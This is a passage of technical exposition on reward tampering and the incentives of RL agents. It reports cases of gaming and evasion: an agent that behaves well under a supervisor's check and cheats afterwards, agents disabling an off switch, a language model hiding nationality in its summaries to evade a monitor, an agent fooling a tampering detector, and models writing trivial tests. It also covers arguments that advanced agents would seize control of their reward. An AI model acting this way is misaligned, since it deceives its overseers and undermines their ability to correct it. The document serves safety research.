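Empirical Sarsa converges under these conditions only if its equations have a solution, which they may not. In one example, the first action ends the episode with a reward of 2 and the second with a reward of −2. The third gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the start, but if the policy picks it with certainty, the system substitutes the second action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the third action is worth more than 2 as long as the policy sometimes picks something else, so the policy should always pick it. If it does, the third action is worth $1-0.9\times 2=-0.8$, and the policy should switch to the first.

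Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those that score well. They aim to maximise reward but are not guaranteed to do so, because they can get stuck at a local optimum.

### The supervisor's simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in an environment with imperfect oversight. The agent chooses between a task in simulation and the same task in reality, but has a 10% chance of getting the other one. Completing the task honestly earns the agent a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function raises each reward by 1. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

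Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column follows from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

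An agent that chose the real task and always completed it honestly would receive an expected reward of 1.8, and three of the four algorithms received less than that. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept attempting an exploit that the supervisor kept stopping. Empirical Sarsa predicted this problem in the real task and stayed in the simulation. Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more data, but found a policy that behaves well while the supervisor is checking and cheats afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two agents with the lowest reward may be preferable, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward function has a flaw.

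Two further tasks came from test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent passes a bottle of whisky, and drinking it gives a small reward but then replaces 90% of the agent's choices with random actions. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions does so whether the interference comes from a supervisor or from the whisky. The realistic and ignorant recursions similarly treated a correction and a power surge the same way.

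Leike and colleagues had seen Q-learning and Sarsa differ in this way and suspected that the difference came from off-policy versus on-policy learning. An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning learns about a policy other than the one it is following, while an on-policy algorithm learns about the policy it is following. Langlois and Everitt's results contradict this explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ends up behaving like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they behave differently from Q-learning and, in the oversight task, from each other. A designer therefore can't predict an agent's response from whether its algorithm is on-policy or off-policy, and has to look at where the update gets its next action.

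The four objectives don't cover every algorithm. In a final experiment, three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tended to execute the actions that the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and averaged −0.46, while evolution strategies mostly chose the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's objective to future work.

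### What carries over to the reward channel

These results concern modified actions, whereas tampering with the reward channel modifies the observed reward. The Bellman optimality equation contains the reward but not $P_A$. If Q-learning receives the observed reward, it learns to maximise that reward, including whatever a tampered channel delivers.

The robot vacuum cleaner that can rewrite its firmware shows the difference. Rewriting had a value of 9, and sweeping for one more step first had a value of 8.7. Suppose its owner now watches through a camera and replaces nine out of ten attempted rewrites with a step of sweeping. The robot can stop these interventions by switching off the camera, which takes one unrewarded step.

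For a reward maximiser, repeatedly attempting the rewrite under supervision is worth about 7.6, while switching off the camera first is worth $0.9\times 9=8.1$, so it switches off the camera. Q-learning learns from executed actions, so it values a rewrite at 9 whether or not the owner is watching. It therefore leaves the camera on, but it still keeps trying to rewrite the firmware and, on average, succeeds on the tenth attempt.

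Even this protection depends on whether the training log records the robot's commands or the actions that the machine executed. If it records the commands, an overridden command looks like an ordinary transition with an uncertain result. Q-learning then learns a value of about 8.0 for the supervised attempt and 8.1 for switching off the camera, so the robot switches off the camera. Langlois and Everitt similarly note that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it were trained on the agent's own choices instead of the random replacements.

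The convergence theorem also requires the robot to try every action in every state repeatedly, including rewriting intact firmware, so somebody would have to restore the firmware after each trial. If the owner never lets a rewrite happen, the robot keeps its initial guess about the value of rewriting and does not learn that rewriting is worthless.

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may naturally consider time inconsistency, while off-policy agents such as Q-learning may naturally ignore it. This applies to current-reward agents, which already score the future with their current reward function. A change of reward function affects such an agent only through its later actions, so it resembles a modified action. Choosing Q-learning therefore settles how a current-reward agent treats its future selves, but doesn't ensure that the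 agent uses its current reward function to score the future in the first place.

### Separate values for rocks and diamonds

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes a way to train an agent that has no incentive to tamper with its reward, without giving it a model of the world to plan with. The test is a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world in which words on the grid define the reward function and the agent can push those words around. The user wants diamonds, and the initial words reward diamonds. But there are more rocks than diamonds, so an agent can collect more reward by first pushing the reward word so that rocks earn reward, then gathering rocks.

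The agent learns two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. At each step it reads the current reward description to decide which to maximise. Pushing the word puts neither a rock nor a diamond in the goal area, so neither value function gives the agent a reason to do it. If the agent pushes the word by accident, it switches to gathering rocks.

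A standard agent soon learned to tamper and collected more observed reward than the current-reward agent. The current-reward agent did not tamper, and it did much better at the intended task of collecting diamonds.

The design works because someone divided the reward into a few countable parts and told the agent how the reward description combines them. Everitt and colleagues call this query access to the reward function. They expect that most algorithms that plan with a learned model could use it fairly easily, because they can score simulated futures with any function, but that model-free algorithms may be harder to convert. A robot vacuum cleaner could learn a separate value function for clean floor, but the parts are far less obvious for an assistant whose reward is a user's opinion of an essay. The experiment also assumed that the counts of rocks and diamonds were correct. If the agent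 could make the counter miscount, both value functions would be trained on false counts.

### Feedback on actions not taken

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves the reward channel open to tampering but changes which action the feedback applies to. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. It can therefore optimise each step separately, with a discount factor of 0. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It executes one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the answer changes only the probability of the action it asked about.

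Suppose a robot sweeps half the time and tapes over its sensor half the time. The supervisor's approval is 1 for sweeping and 0 for taping, but taping adds 10 to the reading the robot receives at that step. If the robot always asks about the action it executes, it reads 1 for sweeping and 10 for taping, so it learns to tape. If it chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it executes, the tape is on for half the questions about each action. The average reading is then $1+5=6$ for sweeping and $0+5=5$ for taping. Taping raises both averages by 5, so sweeping still scores higher by 1.

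The general argument concerns the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. Let $k$ be the action in the query, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval and $c_{s'}$ the corruption in the state $s'$ that the executed action leads to. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr].$$

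The second term splits into a product because the query and the executed action are independent. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so any changes in them cancel out. The corruption therefore drops out, leaving the update the agent would have received through a secure channel. When the agent asks about its own action, $c_{s'}$ depends on $k$, so the term no longer splits into a product and the gradient points towards tampering.

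The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to the answer whatever the question. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for questions about those actions. For example, a robot might persuade its owner that taped sensors are a good idea. The supervisor must also be able to judge actions the robot never takes, which may be harder than judging the ones it takes.

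When Uesato and colleagues ran the Q-learning version on a two-action problem with the same numbers as the robot's, the learned values favoured the corrupting action at almost every step. The query and the executed action are independent given the current policy, but the policy changes during training. When the agent favours taping, it both tapes more and asks about taping more, so questions about taping tend to coincide with inflated readings. Weighting each update in inverse proportion to the probability of the query corrects for this. With the correction, the learned values favoured the right action for over 80% of training in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, this happened in 15 runs, and in none when the agent asked about its own actions.

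This matters for certificates because a causal diagram of a single step contains no path from the queried action to the corruption. Both versions of the algorithm receive identical feedback and would have passed the path rule, but only one is safe. Uesato and colleagues therefore define an algorithm's incentives by the policy it converges to and the direction of its expected updates, without assuming a utility function.

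### The test in REALab

Uesato and colleagues then trained neural networks in REALab, the simulated world where blocks on the floor encode the feedback. In the main task, the agent gathers small apples worth 1 each, then opens a door to reach a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
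|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row received its rewards directly and had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate, while the decoupled Q-learning agent tampered twice as often.

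Approval without decoupling already removed most of the tampering. Those agents optimised one step at a time, so they did not seek out the blocks, but they did throw or carry one if it lay on their way to the apples. Decoupling dealt with this remaining tampering.

The detector, a neural network trained to recognise tampering, ended the episode when its confidence was high. It caught all tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

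These results are from 2020, and most agents had two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was far better informed than a person would be. Kumar and colleagues, who built REALab, point out that the blocks play a smaller part in its tasks than people do in real ones, which makes tampering less likely in REALab.

### Optimising one step at a time

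A more recent method relies on short-sightedness alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

at each step, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. All of the agent's incentive to look ahead comes from the overseer, and none from rewards that arrive later.

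For the vacuum cleaner that can rewrite its firmware, tampering had the higher value only when the discount factor exceeded 0.6. MONA sets the factor to 0, so the robot compares 0.6 for sweeping with 0 for rewriting, and it sweeps unless the overseer's approval for rewriting makes up the difference. If the designer lengthens the horizon to improve performance, a small increase can make rewriting the better choice again. With later rewards discounted at 0.9, looking two steps further ahead is enough.

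Short-sightedness does not prevent tampering that brings an immediate reward. If a robot in a dirty room has tape within reach, taping over its sensor yields 1 immediately, while sweeping yields an expected 0.5, so a robot with a discount factor of 0 uses the tape. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that MONA addresses only reward hacking that takes several steps. Their incentive theorem, which uses the path rule, shows no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it leaves an incentive to control the present reward and the overseer's present approval. A MONA agent may therefore still have an incentive to mislead its overseer about its current action.

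Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. One environment is a small grid in which the agent should push a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. An agent that first pushes one box in front of the camera can then score with both. This is reward-input tampering that needs preparation, and of the three environments it is the closest to what a certificate would address. They computed the agent's policy by value iteration, the repeated substitution that solves a Bellman equation. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent pushed one box into the hole and left the camera clear. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of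 noise, some horizons gave good performance without tampering.

The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two-step episodes. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward by passing those tests. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their thoroughness. Across ten runs, ordinary training led to tests so simple that bad code could pass them. The MONA models had lower observed reward, but their code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

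In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced models that almost never triggered the monitor but still scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, because they had learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. The model described the finances of one Welsh applicant, whose loan the data marked for approval, favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it described the same finances with suspicion. The MONA models scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing it did not affect their decisions.

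### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues also found an easy way to undermine the method. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary with the result of having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from that summary. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality again affected the decisions.

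A theorem in the MONA paper explains why. It shows that if the approval equals the optimal discounted value of the next state, a MONA agent finds a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. The paper presents this as evidence that MONA can perform well, but the theorem holds whether or not the rewards are the right ones. If an engineer computes the vacuum cleaner's approval from observed rewards, rewriting the firmware earns an approval of 9 and sweeping earns 8.1. Adding the immediate rewards gives 9 and 8.7, exactly the Q-values of the far-sighted robot. The approval has restored the incentive to tamper, even though the discount factor is still 0. If the owner instead bases the approval on how clean the floor will be, sweeping comes to $0.6+5.4=6$ and rewriting to at most 5.4.

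A certificate for a MONA agent is therefore mostly a claim about the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues rank approval as safest when it reflects only whether the overseer could use the action to finish the task. The more the approval depends on what actually happens afterwards, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. But with the safer kind of approval, the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

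They also do not claim a guarantee. A myopic agent may take the first step of a long scheme because that step looks good on its own. If the vacuum cleaner can rewrite its firmware while it sweeps, sweeping gives a reward of 0.6 at that step with or without the rewrite, and the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. In one of their examples, a one-step agent collects a total of 91 and a two-step agent collects −91.

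### Selection outside the training loop

A designer can choose a safe update rule and still lose its benefit, because the update rule is rarely the only process that shapes an agent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. A change in the training regime can reveal it. In the paper's counterexample to myopic training, an outer loop compares whole learners and copies the more successful ones. Each learner's own updates may ignore the future, but the outer loop selects for whatever raised performance over the whole period.

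Suppose that a manufacturer trains many robot vacuum cleaners for 100 steps each, with different discount factors. Those with a factor below 0.6 sweep throughout and collect a total reward of 60. Those with a higher factor rewrite their firmware at the first step and collect 99. If the manufacturer copies the settings of the top scorers, the next generation will be far-sighted and will tamper, even if almost all of the first generation were myopic. Fixing the factor at 0 helps, but if the manufacturer also copies learned weights, a robot that rewrites its firmware by chance still scores highest and passes on the behaviour. The outcome depends on whether the robots' own updates remove this behaviour faster than selection spreads it.

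Engineers run loops of this kind deliberately. Population-based training, for example, adjusts a group of learners on one timescale and selects among them on another, which Uesato and colleagues say can make it hard to tell what a system optimises. Choosing the best of several finished models has a similar effect. In the MONA programming task, a developer who picked the model with the highest observed reward would have picked one that wrote trivial tests.

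Krueger and colleagues are mainly concerned with a recommender system that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by making them easier to predict, either by changing the users themselves or by changing which people use it. A myopic update rule may hide the incentive to make users easier to predict, but a developer who keeps whichever version was most accurate over the past month could reveal it without changing the update rule.

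## From the optimal policy to the policy actually learned

Given an objective and an algorithm, training produces a neural network rather than the optimal policy. The network contains estimates of Q-values or, with some methods, only a rule for choosing actions. A proof about optimal agents applies to this learned agent only if its estimates are accurate enough and it pursues the quantity that the recursion defines. Either condition can fail without any sign in the training log.

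### How accurate the values must be

The robot vacuum cleaner can spend a step rewriting its firmware. The ignorant recursion scores the robot's future with the current reward function, which gives sweeping a value of 6 and rewriting a value of 5.4. The action gap, the difference in Q-value between the best action and the tampering action, is therefore 0.6.

Suppose every learned Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. At worst, the learned value of sweeping is $\varepsilon$ too low and that of rewriting is $\varepsilon$ too high. A greedy robot, which always takes the action with the highest learned value, is therefore certain to sweep only if the gap between the true values exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.3. If the robot can rewrite its routine while it sweeps, sweeping is worth 6 with or without the rewrite, and no degree of accuracy guarantees that the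 robot will leave the routine alone.

Designers can't measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because they don't know the true values. They can measure the Bellman residual, which is the difference between the two sides of the recursion when the learned values stand on both. If the residual is at most $\rho$ for every state and action, then

$$\varepsilon\le\rho+\gamma\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\varepsilon\le\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

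A learned value can be wrong by the Bellman residual at its own step plus the discounted error in the value of the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error can be ten times the residual, so guaranteeing an error below 0.3 requires a residual below 0.03. That limit applies to every enlarged state, including those with rigged firmware that the robot has never visited.

The limit is tight. Suppose the residual is −0.03 for sweeping with intact firmware, and +0.03 both for the rewrite and for sweeping afterwards. The learned value of sweeping is then 5.7 with intact firmware and 6.3 with rigged firmware. Rewriting is worth $0.03+0.9\times 6.3=5.7$, the same as sweeping with intact firmware, so the gap has closed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is still 0.6, but the residual must be below 0.003, which is 0.005% of sweeping's value of 60.

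Errors in the learned values can also hide an incentive to tamper. If the robot maximises observed reward, rewriting is worth 9 and sweeping for one more step first is worth 8.7. If the robot undervalues rewriting and overvalues sweeping by slightly more than 0.15 each, it keeps sweeping, and correcting these errors would make it tamper.

### Small residuals and large errors

In practice, designers compute the residual on recorded data. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that this residual can reveal little about the values. They study the value of a fixed policy, which for the vacuum cleaner could be always sweeping.

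Errors in successive states partly cancel in the Bellman residual when they have the same sign. If a network overestimates every value by 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, the residual is only 1. At that discount factor, an average residual of 1 is compatible with an average error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

A uniform error doesn't change what a greedy robot does, because it raises the estimated value of every action equally. But if the network overrates only the states with rigged firmware, by 1, the residual in those states is only 0.1, yet rewriting the firmware appears to be worth $0.9\times 7=6.3$, more than sweeping.

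Missing data cause a worse failure. In an example from Fujimoto and colleagues, every reward is zero, and the data contain a single transition from one state to another. A network can give the first state any value $C$ and the second state $C/\gamma$. The residual on the data is then zero for every $C$, although both true values are zero. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that such false solutions exist whenever the policy would lead from a state-action pair in the data to one that is missing.

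The vacuum cleaner's log might contain many sweeping steps and one rewrite, after which an engineer stopped the robot and restored the firmware. The log then has no steps taken with rigged firmware, so it doesn't constrain the value of that state. If the network assigns the state a value of 10, rewriting is worth 9 and the residual is zero on every recorded step. The correct figure under the current reward function is 5.4.

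Fujimoto and colleagues also tested this on five simulated robot-control tasks, using data from increasingly noisy versions of an expert policy. One method minimised the residual directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trained the network towards targets computed from a frozen copy of itself. On the humanoid task with the noisiest data, the first method had a mean squared residual of 0.07 and an average value error equal to 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared residual of 484 and an error of 10%. Choosing the network with the smaller residual would therefore have meant choosing the one with the larger value error.

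Fitted Q-evaluation did better because the network generalised from recorded states to missing ones. A certificate would therefore depend on how the network generalises to tampered states. If the network's input includes the room but not the firmware, it assigns sweeping a value of 6 whether or not the firmware is rigged. A value of 6 is correct for current-reward evaluation, but if the robot is supposed to maximise observed reward, the true value with rigged firmware is 10.

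The residual does bound the error when it is measured on the states and actions the policy encounters from the action being valued onwards. The error in that action's value is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average absolute residual, with later steps discounted. To check the value of rewriting the firmware, engineers would therefore have to rewrite it and let the robot run, preferably in a simulator. The experiments used deterministic simulations without tampering, so they don't show how often this problem leads to tampering, but the proof about missing data applies to any learned value function.

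### Actions the robot has never tried

Suppose that a robot learns from observed reward by Q-learning, starts with every value at 0, and never tries the rewrite. After a year, its value for sweeping has settled at 6 and its value for rewriting is still 0. The 0 is just the initial value that the programmer set, so the gap between the two values doesn't show a strong preference for sweeping. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't cover an action that the robot never tries.

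Now the robot rewrites its firmware once by accident. It receives 0 for that step and 1 for each step afterwards. If each update replaces the old estimate completely, the value of the rigged state rises from 0 to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and reaches 6.86 after eleven steps. Many agents store their past steps and train on them again. When this robot trains again on its stored rewrite, the value of rewriting rises from 0 to $0.9\times 6.86$, or 6.18. That is already higher than the value of sweeping, so if the owner restores the firmware, the robot will rewrite it at the next opportunity.

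The absence of tampering in past trials is therefore weak evidence that a robot won't tamper in the next one. If it tries rewriting its reward at random once in a thousand steps on average, it has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without trying it. If the robot stores its value estimates in a neural network instead of a table, updating the estimates for other actions also changes the initial estimate for the untried action.

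Blocking the action during training prevents the robot from learning the action's value by trying it. This doesn't help against a robot that plans with a model of the world, because it could learn what firmware does from other experience and calculate the 9 without ever having rewritten any.

### Reward as a training signal

Even accurate predictions of reward would not make reward the robot's goal. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward to a completed task when it can have only one.

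In Turner's main example, a person presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that makes the agent's recent decisions, such as picking up rubbish it recognises, more likely in similar situations. Later, the agent works out that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened decisions aimed at the button, and pressing it would only train the agent to press it more.

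A policy-gradient method makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them. If the robot vacuum cleaner has only ever swept, every update comes from sweeping, and the value of 9 for rewriting never enters the calculation.

Turner accepts that convergence theorems guarantee an optimal policy when their conditions hold, but he thinks those conditions never hold for a general agent in the real world. If they held for people, a drug on the other side of the world that was rewarding enough would force everyone to travel there and take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

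Training favours policies that collect a lot of reward, but it favours everything that coincides with reward just as strongly. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who pursue it.

He also expects an intelligent agent that cares about tidy rooms to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the agent into one that no longer tidies. The theorem on realistic agents rests on the same reasoning, with the original utility function in place of a learned goal, and the argument has the same drawback here. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the agent would probably still want control of the button, to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. An agent that doesn't care about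 reward can therefore have an incentive to interfere with the reward channel.

In a note added in September 2023, Turner restricts his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO, which leaves out Q-learning and agents that plan with a learned model. He also concedes that an agent that hits the button early, while exploring, will become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. The conclusion depends on the agent's training history, so a certificate would have to document that history.

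Turner had not analysed what happens when developers pretrain a language model before reinforcement learning. This is a large omission because a pretrained model may have read thousands of descriptions of reward before receiving its first reward, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

### Why training might still favour reward-seeking

The best-known reply came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in the comments on Turner's essay. He agreed that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to do the task, so he usually expects training to select reward-seeking policies over time. He added that incomplete exploration would preserve the task as the system's goal only if reward matched the task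 perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

In Lukas Finnveden's example of an imperfect match, people rate an AI's work, and the AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's dust sensor can't see under the sofa. A robot whose goal is a clean floor spends a tenth of its time under the sofa and gets no reward for that time, so its reward falls from 0.6 to 0.54 per step. A robot whose goal is a good sensor reading skips the sofa and gets the full 0.6. Training steadily favours the second robot, even though nobody has rewritten any firmware.

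However, a third robot that has simply learned to avoid sofas also gets 0.6, so one mismatch between reward and task is not enough to tell a robot that seeks reward from one with a slightly different task. Christiano's argument gets stronger with more mismatches, because a robot would need a separate habit for each, while predicting the reward handles all of them. Turner also allows that a broad curriculum, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might reinforce thinking about reward across many tasks.

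Steve Byrnes, another commenter, defended a weaker form of Turner's claim: the agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. The agent's first few successes bring both reward and task completion, so it may come to want either or both. If it ends up wanting the task and is already aware of its situation, it may deliberately avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward. Richard Ngo added that, even without deliberate avoidance, incomplete exploration can leave an agent with some other goal before training converges. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict how an update will change it should also be able to predict the reward and pursue it. Turner answered that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew that the brain has reward circuits.

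The behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes reinforcement learning in a way that accommodates both sides. It treats training as strengthening patterns inside the network according to the behaviour they cause. A circuit for grabbing rubbish gains influence if grabbing rubbish brings reward, and a circuit that predicts reward and acts on the prediction can gain influence in the same way. Which one dominates depends on what the network contained at the start and which rewards it encountered.

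### The number on the box and the number in the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) argue that sufficiently advanced agents will interfere with their reward. Their argument starts from an agent that must learn what its reward depends on. It doesn't require training to have made the agent love reward in Turner's sense. Cohen explains the steps in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea interview about the paper.

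Suppose a magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. The box removes the usual worry that somebody specified the reward badly. Everything the agent has seen fits both the distal hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis, that reward equals the number that reaches the camera.

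The agent can distinguish them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

This requires four assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes valuing information. It must not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis, and it must lose little by running the experiment.

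The vacuum cleaner's numbers show how little doubt is enough. The robot has always received 0.6 for sweeping. Either the reward follows the state of the floor, or it follows whatever number the firmware sends. Let $p$ be the robot's probability for the second hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, rewriting the firmware is worth 9. If not, the robot wastes a step and rewriting is worth 5.4. Rewriting is then better than sweeping when

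$$9p+5.4(1-p)>6,$$

or $p>1/6$, the same threshold as for a rewrite that might fail. With a discount factor of 0.999999, it falls to about one in 670,000. A cheaper test lowers it further. With the original discount factor, if the robot can test the firmware at the cost of a tenth of one step's sweeping, a probability of just over 2% justifies the test.

Interference leads to catastrophe under two more assumptions, that some available course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward and that a much more advanced agent will beat people in a contest it can win. In their short account republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent would never finish securing its camera, because more energy can always reduce the remaining risk from asteroids or meddling humans. For a vacuum cleaner that already gets a reward of 1 per step, cutting the chance of a permanent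 shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the value from about 9.2 to 9.9. If nothing else can raise the vacuum cleaner's reward, any smaller risk that remains is still worth removing.

### Where that argument can fail

Cohen gives chess as an exception. To a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than the proximal one, which involves a planet, a computer and a signal that someone could intercept. The program would never test the proximal hypothesis, and chess moves would give it almost no way to do so. This bias toward the simpler hypothesis disappears when a task already requires the agent to understand computers and cameras, because the proximal hypothesis then adds very little complexity.

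In the interview, a host suggested teaching the agent to reject the proximal hypothesis by holding up the paper during training and pressing a button to mark that reward as false. Cohen replied that this would not rule out a slightly longer version of the hypothesis, in which reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody presses the button. He would like researchers to find out whether enough interventions of this kind might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider.

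The argument also fails for short horizons, since a vacuum cleaner with a discount factor below 0.6 prefers sweeping. Cohen's other remedies include a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by its worst outcome under the hypotheses the agent still finds plausible. For the vacuum cleaner, the worst outcome of rewriting is worth 5.4 and the worst outcome of sweeping is worth 6, so it sweeps. This protection ends if an accident refutes the distal hypothesis, because the worst outcome of rewriting then rises to 9.

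The hosts put Turner's objection to Cohen, who suggested dropping the word "reward". An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games needs some observation, such as the score, to learn what counts as success in each one. Whatever it treats as evidence about its goal reaches it through a physical channel that it can interfere with. Cohen would describe a program that "just wants to win at chess" as one convinced that reward comes from winning. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

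This answer is convincing for agents that have to discover their goals while they work. It is weaker for a policy that stops receiving reward after training and already has everything it needs to do its job. The argument then applies only to other signals the policy treats as evidence of success, such as a user typing "perfect, that's great". Cohen responds that agents that can't see reward after deployment will be less capable in some settings. That may well be true, but it is a forecast about which agents developers will build.

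Cohen replies that evolution works slowly and only on what has actually happened. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate such new situations and correct the policy before they arise. Turner's restriction to model-free methods excludes this case, so the two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

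Cohen also doubts that somewhat weaker agents would cause somewhat smaller disasters. An agent that can't keep control of its reward would expect people to shut it down for anything that looks bad, so tampering would be a poor plan. Cohen's argument therefore also implies that such an agent would behave well, and observing good behaviour does not favour Turner's view over Cohen's.

### One training record, several goals

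If the vacuum cleaner never had a chance to tamper during training, its record of steady sweeping is compatible with very different goals.

| What training produced | Rewrites its firmware? | Response to the winter update |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of sweeping | no | accepts it |
| A wish for a clean floor | no | may block it |
| A wish for observed reward | yes, if it knows how | accepts it |
| A wish to stay in service | only if that helps | accepts it |

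A recursion over observed reward is accurate only for the third robot. It overstates the tampering incentive of the first, which doesn't plan. The second and fourth pursue goals that are not in the recursion, so it cannot predict that the second will switch off its receiver to keep the owner from changing its routine. A certificate based on current-reward evaluation fits the second robot, at least for self-serving rewrites. But if training has produced the third robot, the certificate understates the tampering incentive, because it assigns rewriting a value of 5.4 while the robot values it at 9.

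More sweeping won't distinguish these robots, so engineers have to create situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, for instance by offering reward without a clean floor, as in Turner's definition. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that idealised reward-seekers would probably be noticeable at first in such experiments, which it calls honest tests. It argues that this is less likely for agents with related goals, such as being deployed or gaining influence. Like reward-seeking, these goals are plausible because they are simple and fit the whole of training, but an agent that pursues influence is harder to spot.

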